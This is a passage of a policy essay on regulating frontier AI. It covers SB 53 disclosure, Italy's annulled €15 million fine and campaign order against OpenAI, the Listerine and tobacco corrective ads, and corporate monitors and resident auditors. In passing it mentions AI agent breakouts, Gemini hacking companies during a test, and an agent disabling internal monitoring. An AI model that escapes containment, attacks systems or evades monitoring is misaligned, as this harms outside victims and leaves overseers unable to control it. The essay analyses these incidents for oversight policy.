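SB 53 has led AI developers to publish more documents. Anthropic, for example, published a framework for complying with it in December 2025. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how complete such documents are. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and it may be short, since Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold.

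Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against a published safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could hardly have made the accusation without the published framework, but the vague wording gave OpenAI a defense.

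The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about their data, models and products. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers made the questions harder and the mix of companies changed, so the decline in openness is probably smaller than it looks. These scores predate SB 53, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging its effect.

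### Restaurants, factories and software licenses

Disclosure has been studied much more in other fields. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers started paying attention to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

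This became the standard example of disclosure that works, but there is no longer good evidence for its most important result, that the restaurant grades prevented illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors had to report. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. Other Southern California counties showed the same drop without changing their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner.

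There is a stronger case that the US Toxics Release Inventory worked. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Other environmental rules also got stricter in those years, so the drop alone is weak evidence that disclosure reduced releases.

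Two studies of share prices are more persuasive. James Hamilton found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut emissions more than other companies in their industries.

But the factories reported their own figures. When Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared them with readings from government air monitors in 2006, they found that for some chemicals the air had not improved as much as the companies claimed. A regulator can measure a factory's pollution from outside its fence, but nobody has an equivalent way to check a developer's internal experiments.

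In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails because so much has to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and people have to read them, understand them and make a better decision. Each new notice also leaves people less attention for the others.

A study of software licenses supports critics of mandatory disclosure. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 people who visited the websites of 90 software companies over one month. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it.

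### Informing consumers and informing regulators

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mostly right about ordinary users of AI, since hardly any of them will read a 200-page safety report before using a chatbot. But disclosure can work without ordinary readers. The toxics inventory had its better results because investors and journalists read its tables of chemical releases and companies responded.

Even perfectly informed consumers would do little to reduce frontier-level risk, because it falls on everyone. Diners who choose a cleaner restaurant lower their own risk of getting sick, but a customer who leaves OpenAI for a more careful company gets no extra protection if an OpenAI agent attacks the local hospital. That customer therefore has good reason to pick the model that writes better code.

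A regulator can act for everyone who bears the risk. It can also receive facts that would be dangerous to publish, such as how a model helped someone with a weapon or which flaw let an agent escape. Other developers may need some of these facts too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) stresses the importance of getting timely information to the right people. Several leading developers have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use it are unclear.

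Confidential reports help only if the recipient can understand them and act on them. Under SB 53, developers send them to an emergency-management agency that has no power to order changes, though it may pass incident reports to other agencies, and the attorney general can sue. The AI Office is better placed to act because it can read a developer's answers, test the model and restrict it, although its staff is small. Secrecy also prevents the public from knowing whether an official failed to act on an alarming report. Publishing basic facts about each incident while keeping the technical details confidential would reduce that problem.

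### Whether disclosure punishes candor

Lawsuits that quote developers' own admissions, as California's does, give developers a reason to disclose less. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also describes legal exposure as a reason for them to withhold information.

A simple calculation shows when this worry is justified. Let *L* be what an incident costs the developer once it is public, *d* the chance that it comes out even if the developer says nothing, and *S* the extra penalty for concealing it. A company that cares only about money will report the incident if

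**L < d × (L + S)**

Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became known. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for concealment, reporting the incident costs less on average than concealing it only if the chance of discovery is above 98%. If that chance is 20%, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. The law can also make reporting cheaper. If a confidential report with some legal protection costs the company only $10 million, reporting is less expensive on average at a 20% chance of discovery, even with the $1 million penalty.

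Disclosure requirements can therefore hurt companies that report candidly, but mainly when the penalty for not reporting is small, as it is in California. The toxics inventory avoided much of this problem because every large factory had to report, so no company stood out merely for reporting.

Regulators could make reporting less risky for AI developers by following aviation's example. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The program now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. GovAI suggests piloting a similar safe harbor for AI developers that report early and candidly. But a company with billions of dollars of revenue has much more at stake than a pilot who reports a wrong turn, so the same offer may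 not be enough to persuade it to report.

Developers have not stopped disclosing incidents so far, but California sued only three weeks ago, and it is too early to tell whether the suit has made companies more guarded. Before the suit, Anthropic and Meta announced breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's in July. In September, also before the suit, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). Google had waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

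Incidents that affect people outside the company are fairly likely to be discovered, because victims, researchers or journalists may notice them. When an agent disables monitoring inside the company and nobody outside is affected, the chance of discovery is close to zero. Employees may be the only people who can report such an incident, and SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from its protections before the bill passed. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but it helps only if someone inside the company has seen the problem and is willing to report it.

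## Orders to run a public information campaign

A notice on a company's website reaches only people who visit the site. In March 2023 ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. That is about 3% of the population, but OpenAI had probably trained its models on text about many more Italians. To reach the rest, the Garante ordered the company to advertise.

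### The campaign of May 2023

The Garante first demanded a campaign as one of its conditions for letting ChatGPT back into Italy after the 2023 block. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave OpenAI until May 15 to run the campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The campaign could not promote the product, and OpenAI had to agree the content with the regulator first. OpenAI had to tell people that it had probably collected their data for training, that its website explained how, and that they could use an online tool to have their data deleted.

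On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had complied. *La Repubblica*'s business supplement had published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, which partly covered how people could keep their data out of training. OpenAI had also bought space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, put up a web page, and started work on an educational video that it hoped to release with the Garante.

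Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plans for newspapers and television fell short of its expectations and that it could not judge the social media plans without more detail. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo. Its later decision doesn't mention any broadcast, so the campaign apparently consisted of one day in newspapers and a web page.

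OpenAI called the episode a misunderstanding and offered to run a new campaign jointly with the Garante. It told the regulator that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, no marketing department and only about five weeks to prepare. These are fair excuses for a clumsy campaign, but they don't explain why OpenAI failed to send the text to the regulator before publishing it.

### The decision of November 2024

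The Garante found five breaches of the GDPR and fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 revenue.

| Breach | What the Garante found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT | €9 million for the first three breaches together |
| Transparency | The privacy policy was only in English and told non-users nothing about training | |
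| Age checks | There were none, although OpenAI's terms required parental permission for users under 18 | |
| Data leak of March 20, 2023 | OpenAI told the Irish regulator but not the Italian one; the leak may have affected 440 Italians | €320,000 |
| The 2023 campaign | OpenAI had not agreed it with the Garante, and it was too brief and limited to reach the public | €5.68 million |

The failed campaign accounted for 38% of the fine, almost 18 times as much as the unreported leak. The Garante treated OpenAI's breach of the campaign order as serious because it had made compliance with that order a condition of ChatGPT's return to Italy.

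The Garante also ordered a second campaign, this time for six months, again on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It relied on Article 166(7) of Italy's privacy code, which it had never used this way before (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). The campaign had to teach the public how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data from users and non-users to train its models, and how people can object, correct false information or have their data deleted.

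OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and would have had to start the campaign within 45 days of the Garante's approval. Within 60 days after the campaign ended, it would have had to report on how it was handling people's requests. Counting those requests would have been the most direct way to tell whether the campaign worked.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign order, as a judge confirmed on March 21, 2025. The judge suspended the fine only on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May.

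The second campaign almost certainly never began. The Garante published its decision on December 20, 2024, and if OpenAI received it at about that time, its plan for the campaign was not due until mid-February. By February 12, the court was already scheduling a hearing on the appeal.

On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign order. It ruled only on whether the Garante had the authority to decide the case (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

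Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. That lead regulator decides the case in cooperation with the others. If the company has no EU establishment, as was the case for OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, each national regulator can act on its own territory.

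OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognized it on February 15, 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier but did not decide it until November. It argued that only continuing breaches should pass to Ireland, so it sent Ireland its complaint that ChatGPT made false statements about people and kept the five breaches it considered finished before February 2024.

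The court rejected that distinction. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the Board had described the opinion's subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought it illogical to examine whether a breach had ended, which is part of the merits, just to decide who could examine the merits.

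The GDPR has exceptions for purely local cases and urgent provisional measures, but the court found that neither applied. A national regulator may still be able to use the exception for urgent measures to block a chatbot temporarily when the company has its European base in another country, but a six-month education campaign would be hard to present as urgent.

The court did not consider OpenAI's other nine objections. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, whether its first campaign had satisfied the Garante's order, or whether six months of compulsory advertising was proportionate. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI.

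In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining allegations. Christakis and Monga doubt that it can in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), because its authority comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the breaches occurred. If they are right, a company could launch a product from outside the EU, break the rules, and then escape every pending case by opening an office in Dublin. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment.

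The board said in its opinion that pending cases transfer, which favors the first view. But the opinion is only guidance and may not be able to give Ireland a power that the GDPR does not. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. As of early December 2026, the Irish regulator does not appear to have issued a decision on ChatGPT's launch.

The Garante could have appealed to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. In March it said it needed to see the reasoning for the ruling first, and that reasoning became public on May 28 (PPC Land, 2026). The timeline of the case in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. The usual six-month limit for an appeal ran out in the autumn, so the ruling is probably final, although the Garante could have filed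 an appeal without announcing it.

### Listerine

The Italian case therefore provides no evidence on whether such campaigns work. Better evidence comes from the United States, where regulators and courts have forced companies to correct misleading advertising since the 1970s.

Warner-Lambert had advertised Listerine mouthwash as a remedy for colds and sore throats since 1921. In 1975 the FTC found that the claim was false and ordered the company to say so in its Listerine ads until it had spent about $10 million on them, roughly a year's advertising budget for the product. A federal appeals court upheld the order in *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977). The judges reasoned that if the company merely stopped making the claim, it would continue to profit from a false belief it had built up over decades.

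From 1978 to 1980, Listerine commercials included the sentence "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity." The FTC studied the effect with a series of mail surveys of thousands of households. People used about 40% less mouthwash for colds and sore throats. But 39% of Listerine users still used it for that purpose, and 42% still thought the company was promoting it as a cold remedy.

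The 40% drop is a large change in behavior for one sentence in a mouthwash commercial. However, the campaign was national, so there was no unexposed region for comparison, and some of the drop may have come from news coverage or from the end of the old claims. The belief probably persisted because Warner-Lambert had repeated the claim for about 50 years and corrected it for less than two, in commercials that it designed itself and that still promoted Listerine.

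### The tobacco companies' statements

In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the largest US cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She ordered them to publish statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and secondhand smoke. The companies fought over the wording for 11 years. The statements began to appear in November 2017, in full-page newspaper advertisements and in prime-time television spots that ran for a year. They later appeared on company websites, in cigarette packs and on signs in shops.

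The television spots mostly showed plain text while a voice read it out. One said that smoking kills, on average, 1,200 Americans every day.

Onyema Greg Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues used a 2018 national survey of about 3,500 adults to measure the campaign's reach. About 41% of adults, and about half of smokers, said they had seen at least one of the statements in the previous six months. Younger and less educated people were less likely to have seen them, probably because the court had planned the campaign around newspapers and network television in 2006. These figures rely on memory, and some respondents may have confused the statements with other anti-smoking advertisements.

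It is much less clear whether the statements changed what people believed or did. In an experiment published in 2011, Smith and colleagues showed adults several proposed versions of them. The participants' knowledge improved immediately but fell back toward its earlier level within a week. The US government's main health survey found that 14.0% of adults smoked in 2017, 13.7% in 2018 and 14.0% in 2019. These national figures rule out a dramatic effect but not a small one.

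By 2017 most Americans had known for decades that smoking kills, so the statements gave them less new information than the Listerine correction did. The Italian campaign could have told people more that was new, since many had probably never heard that they could object to OpenAI's use of their data. It would also have run for six months, while the newspaper advertising in 2023 ran for a single day. The campaign might well have raised awareness, but neither American case shows how many people would have filled in OpenAI's form.

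### Rights people can use and risks they can't avoid

A campaign that asks people to protect themselves reduces harm by roughly

**people reached × share who act × harm each of them avoids by acting**

If the Italian campaign had reached 40% of the country's roughly 50 million adults, about the same share as the tobacco statements reached in the United States, it would have reached about 20 million people. If 1% of them had then objected or asked for deletion, OpenAI would have received about 200,000 requests. The 1% is a guess, but even a tenth of that would mean about 20,000 people using a right they might not have known they had.

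The benefit to each person who objected would have been limited. OpenAI told the Garante that when it grants a deletion request, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and excludes it from future training. It did not offer to retrain existing models, so the information could remain in their weights. People who objected before the next training run would have gained the most, which is a reason to run such a campaign early.

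For frontier-level risk, the last term in the formula is close to zero, because customers can't protect themselves from an escaped AI agent by giving up ChatGPT, whereas smokers could respond to the tobacco statements by quitting.

A campaign could inform voters, who can press for stricter laws. But news organizations covered the attack on Hugging Face extensively without a court order, so a compulsory advertisement would have added little. The people who most need a warning about a dangerous model are usually those who can act on it, such as hospital security staff whose software has a flaw that an agent has exploited. A regulator would help them more by ordering the developer to contact them directly within hours.

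Delay is another problem. The tobacco statements took 11 years to appear, and the Listerine correction took almost three. A message about a right to object would still be useful after three years, but a warning about a particular model would probably appear after the developer had retired it.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can argue that a compulsory campaign violates the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Under this argument, the government should deliver its own messages to the public and not force a private company to do it, because otherwise officials could make companies repeat claims that are disputed or politically convenient.

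The usual reply comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Accurate information helps consumers make better choices, and a company has little legitimate interest in withholding it. The case for a correction is especially strong after a court has found that the company misled people.

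Courts have been less willing to make companies admit wrongdoing. In the Listerine case, the judges removed the words "contrary to prior advertising" from the FTC's text because they thought the correction would work without humiliating the company. In 2015, an appeals court rejected a preamble stating that the tobacco companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". The court relied on the anti-racketeering statute, which allows orders to prevent future violations but not to punish past ones.

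As with disclosure orders, California would therefore have a stronger defense under the First Amendment if it made OpenAI advertise plain facts rather than opinions about how dangerous its models are. The facts that are easiest to defend are also the ones OpenAI is most likely to have published already.

A state can avoid most of this dispute by making the company pay for a campaign that someone else writes. In a 1998 settlement with 46 states, the tobacco companies agreed to fund an independent foundation, which then ran an anti-smoking advertising campaign for teenagers called "truth". In a 2005 study, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country where teenagers had seen more or fewer of the advertisements, and attributed about 22% of the national decline in youth smoking from 1999 to 2002 to the campaign.

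The evidence that the advertisements changed behavior is stronger than the evidence for the statements the companies had to make themselves, although areas that saw more of the advertisements may have differed in other ways. The foundation could use emotion and ridicule, which a court could hardly have ordered a cigarette company to aim at itself. A state that can already take money from an AI developer would probably do better to pay an independent group to explain people's rights than to order the developer to do it.

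## Outside monitors and auditors inside the company

A judge who orders OpenAI to keep experimental models off the internet can't directly observe whether the company obeys. The FTC had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statements, and California got little information from its subpoena. Courts and regulators therefore often send an outsider into the company to check compliance.

| | Monitor | Periodic assessor | Resident safety auditor |
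|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for being there | A court order or settlement | Usually a consent order | A law covering all large developers, or an order against one |
| Time in the company | Repeated visits over two or three years | One review every two years, for up to 20 years | Every working day, with no fixed end |
| Main task | Check that the company obeys the order and fixes what went wrong | Check that the company's own program works as described | Look for dangers in current work |
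| Closest example | Apple, 2013 to 2015 | Facebook, since 2012 | Inspectors at US nuclear plants |

A court could order a single company to accept resident auditors as a remedy for a breach. A law that put them in every large developer would not be a remedy, since it would apply without any breach.

### How a monitorship works

Most American monitorships come from criminal settlements with the Justice Department. In a typical deal, prosecutors file charges against a company but agree to drop them after about three years if it keeps its promises, including a promise to accept a monitor.

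The company usually proposes three candidates and prosecutors choose one, subject to approval by senior officials. The department tightened these rules in 2008, after a federal prosecutor in New Jersey had picked John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees. Ashcroft's firm stood to earn between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months' work.

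The company pays the monitor. The settlement limits the mandate to a subject, such as bribery or money laundering, and requires the company to give the monitor access to its offices, staff and records, apart from confidential communications with its lawyers. The monitor writes a work plan, carries out a first review, and sends a report with recommendations to both the company and the prosecutors. The monitor then carries out one or two follow-up reviews to check whether the company has acted on the recommendations. The reports normally stay secret.

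A monitor can't order the company to do anything. If the company thinks a recommendation is impractical or too expensive, it typically has about 60 days to object and suggest another way to reach the same goal. If the two still disagree, prosecutors decide whether the company has complied with the agreement. They can extend the monitorship, usually by up to a year, or revive the charges. They can also end the monitorship early if the company has fixed its problems.

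Judges can appoint monitors too. In 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to monitor Apple's antitrust training and policies for two years. Apple began fighting him almost immediately, objecting to his rate of $1,100 an hour, his $138,432 bill for the first two weeks, and his requests to interview top executives and directors. An appeals court let him stay but read his mandate narrowly. In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship on schedule because Apple's antitrust program had improved, although the department complained that the company had never really cooperated.

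California could ask for something similar. The Unfair Competition Law, under which it is suing OpenAI, expressly lets a judge appoint a receiver, who takes control of a business or its property. Appointing a monitor who only watches and reports is much milder, so a judge could probably do that too.

### Facebook's assessors

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The resulting consent order, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy program for 20 years and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

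In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data on the people who took it and on their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, the firm whose models the FTC later ordered deleted. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. It learned of the transfer in December 2015 from an article in *The Guardian*, asked for the data to be deleted, and did not tell the affected users.

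PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively throughout February 2015 to February 2017, a period that includes the month when Facebook learned that user data had been transferred to Cambridge Analytica. The public version of PwC's report, which is heavily redacted, doesn't mention Cambridge Analytica. Most of the affected users learned about the transfer from the news in March 2018.

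PwC may well have done what the order required. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer who studied such reports in 2018, pointed out that an assessment is much weaker than an audit. The company describes its own controls, and the assessor checks whether they exist and operate, often relying on what managers say. According to the FTC's later complaint, Facebook generally didn't screen outside developers before giving them access to data, but counted on them to accept its rules. An assessor could confirm that developers had accepted the rules without learning anything about what Kogan did with the data.

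The 2019 settlement, which a judge approved in April 2020, tried to fix this.

| | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chose, with FTC approval | The same, but the FTC can also remove the assessor |
| Evidence | Management's statements could carry much of the weight | The assessor must gather facts and run tests, and can't rely primarily on management |
| Reports | Every two years; after the first, the FTC got them only on request | Every two years to the FTC, and every quarter to a privacy committee of the board |
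| Executives | No personal certification | Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter, with penalties for lying |
| Incidents | No specific duty to report them | Facebook must report misuse of 500 or more users' data within 30 days |

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then part of Meta, had violated both orders. It said Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had let some app developers keep receiving private data after promising to cut them off. The FTC also said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt and challenged it in court.

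Most of the conduct alleged in 2023 happened before the new order took effect, so it provides little evidence about whether the stronger assessor made Facebook behave better. But the assessor did report serious problems in its early work, whereas PwC had certified the program while the company was dealing with one of the largest privacy scandals in its history. The different rules on evidence plausibly explain this. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019, but that figure doesn't show how well it protects users' privacy.

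The FTC's 2023 proposal would have barred Meta from launching a new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy program fully complied with the order. The Commission does not appear to have adopted this change. Such a term would give a frontier developer a strong reason to keep its assessor well informed, but it would still allow dangerous experiments on models the company hadn't launched.

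### Whether monitors reduce repeat offending

Prosecutors have used corporate monitors for decades but have not measured their effects well. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no way to assess whether its settlements, with or without monitors, helped to combat corporate crime. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before, but that figure doesn't compare companies that had monitors with those that didn't.

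Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because prosecutors assign monitors to the companies they trust least. Suppose that, without monitors, 40% of the worst companies and 15% of the rest would offend again. If prosecutors put monitors in all of the worst companies and this halved their rate to 20%, those companies would still reoffend more often than the rest. A researcher comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that monitors increase reoffending.

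In a 2009 article based on interviews, Cristie Ford and David Hess, who study corporate regulation, reported that monitors tended to concentrate on written policies and training and did much less about the culture that had led employees to break the law. Such a monitor at an AI developer would check that the company has a procedure for isolating agents but would not ask why engineers skip it.

Bank supervision offers better data because examiners oversee thousands of banks, and researchers can sometimes find differences in scrutiny that are unrelated to how risky a bank is. Bank supervisors have more power than most monitors, so the results apply only partly to other kinds of monitoring.

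The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks fifth in one district therefore gets more of the examiners' time than one that ranks tenth in another, even if it is no bigger. In a 2020 study, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared such banks and found that the more closely supervised ones had less risky loans and steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

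John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden weakening of supervision. In 1983 the office that oversaw savings and loan institutions in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff chose not to go. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with how well the institutions were run, which largely removes the selection problem. Together, these two studies are reasonably good evidence that continued oversight by skilled people can change what a company does.

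The choice of inspector also matters. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied US banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners gave the same banks lower ratings than state examiners did and downgraded them about twice as often.

Monitors can also cost a great deal. In 2011 US regulators ordered large mortgage companies to hire outside consultants to review millions of foreclosures for errors. In early 2013 regulators abandoned most of the reviews and had the companies pay borrowers directly. By then the consultants had earned about $2 billion, compared with the $3.6 billion in direct payments to borrowers.

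### The sale of Character.AI

The first prominent AI case with a court-appointed reviewer was a bankruptcy. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for Chapter 11 protection in October 2026, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It wanted to sell its platform, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

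In 2025, the company had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states replied that nothing compelled the company to keep these limits and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

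A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually gets the assets without the seller's old liabilities, and has no reason to keep a promise that isn't in the contract or the judge's order. In October, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the standard contract that Character.AI filed on November 5 included none of them. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a serious enough problem for the buyer to withdraw.

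The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court for a consumer privacy ombudsman on October 27, and the states backed the request two days later (Rijo, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, 2026). The court agreed, and on November 18 the Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert.

The ombudsman's powers come from the Bankruptcy Code. She can appear at the hearing and tell the judge what the company promised its users, how much privacy they would lose in a sale, and what alternatives would protect them better. She can't stop the sale or impose conditions herself, but the judge can restrict or block the sale of user data (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

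In Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), Oregon's attorney general announced Thomson's appointment as a "court-appointed monitor". The term overstates her role as an ombudsman, because a monitor returns to check on the company, while an ombudsman's work normally ends with the sale. Thomson had 19 days between her appointment and the hearing.

*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that on November 20 the states also asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing the FTC's deletion orders. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. If the records are good, Thomson could use them to identify the affected models, which most outsiders have been unable to do in deletion cases.

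The auction was set for December 1. The next day, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its platform, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The buyer's opening offer had been $10 million. North Carolina's attorney general said the buyer was formed the day before Character.AI selected it as the opening bidder, and that its owners were undisclosed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The News International has since named an investment fund, Octave Fund I, as the buyer's backer. Disney separately won a $20 million license to some of Character.AI's technology.

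Character.AI says the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. This is a real gain for the states, which had objected to the transfer of those accounts, but the data may still include children who signed up with a false age. The company's announcement does not exclude models trained on children's chats from the sale. The sale still needs Judge Brendan Shannon's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and he could add conditions.

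Pressure from the states and the court probably led to the concession, but Thomson's contribution is hard to separate from the objection 42 attorneys general filed two days after her appointment. Her mandate also covers only privacy. If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its most dangerous model might be its most valuable asset. The Bankruptcy Code doesn't provide for anyone to advise the judge on whether the buyer could keep the model secure. A newly formed buyer with little revenue might not even have to publish a safety framework under SB 53.

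### Florida's proposal

On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. The penalties include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitorship and suspension of the company's activity in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies that abet*. The law would apply to companies with "practical control" over an AI product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Lawmakers won't consider it before March unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

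Uthmeier's main example is the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025, who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. A monitor appointed after such a case would presumably check how the company detects and refuses dangerous requests. Such checks could reduce some misuse, including requests for help with weapons.

The proposal might also cover agents that break into other companies' computers, since hacking is a crime. But hacking laws generally require intent, and Uthmeier's office did not release a full bill or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The state would almost never get a monitor if it had to prove that executives knew an agent would attack a particular target. But without any requirement to prove what executives knew,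 every large chatbot company might soon have a monitor, because some of its many millions of users will commit crimes.

Monitorships after a conviction also come late, because prosecutors would first have to investigate the crime, charge the company and win.

### Resident auditors at frontier developers

In its October letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic proposed placing outside safety auditors inside leading AI companies before anything goes wrong. Stanciuc reports that the companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly, and that large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months. This plan was separate from Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered pauses. In its own recommendations five days later, OpenAI also supported placing auditors inside companies.

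Companies rarely ask for inspectors. Both companies were under heavy political pressure in October and may have preferred auditors to stricter rules. Large developers can also bear the cost more easily than smaller competitors can. The idea may still be good, but these motives are a reason to look closely at the terms.

The nuclear industry has the nearest working model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at most operating power plants. They walk the site, read the logs, attend meetings and can visit the control room at night. The Commission employs them and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, much as Anthropic's fund would.

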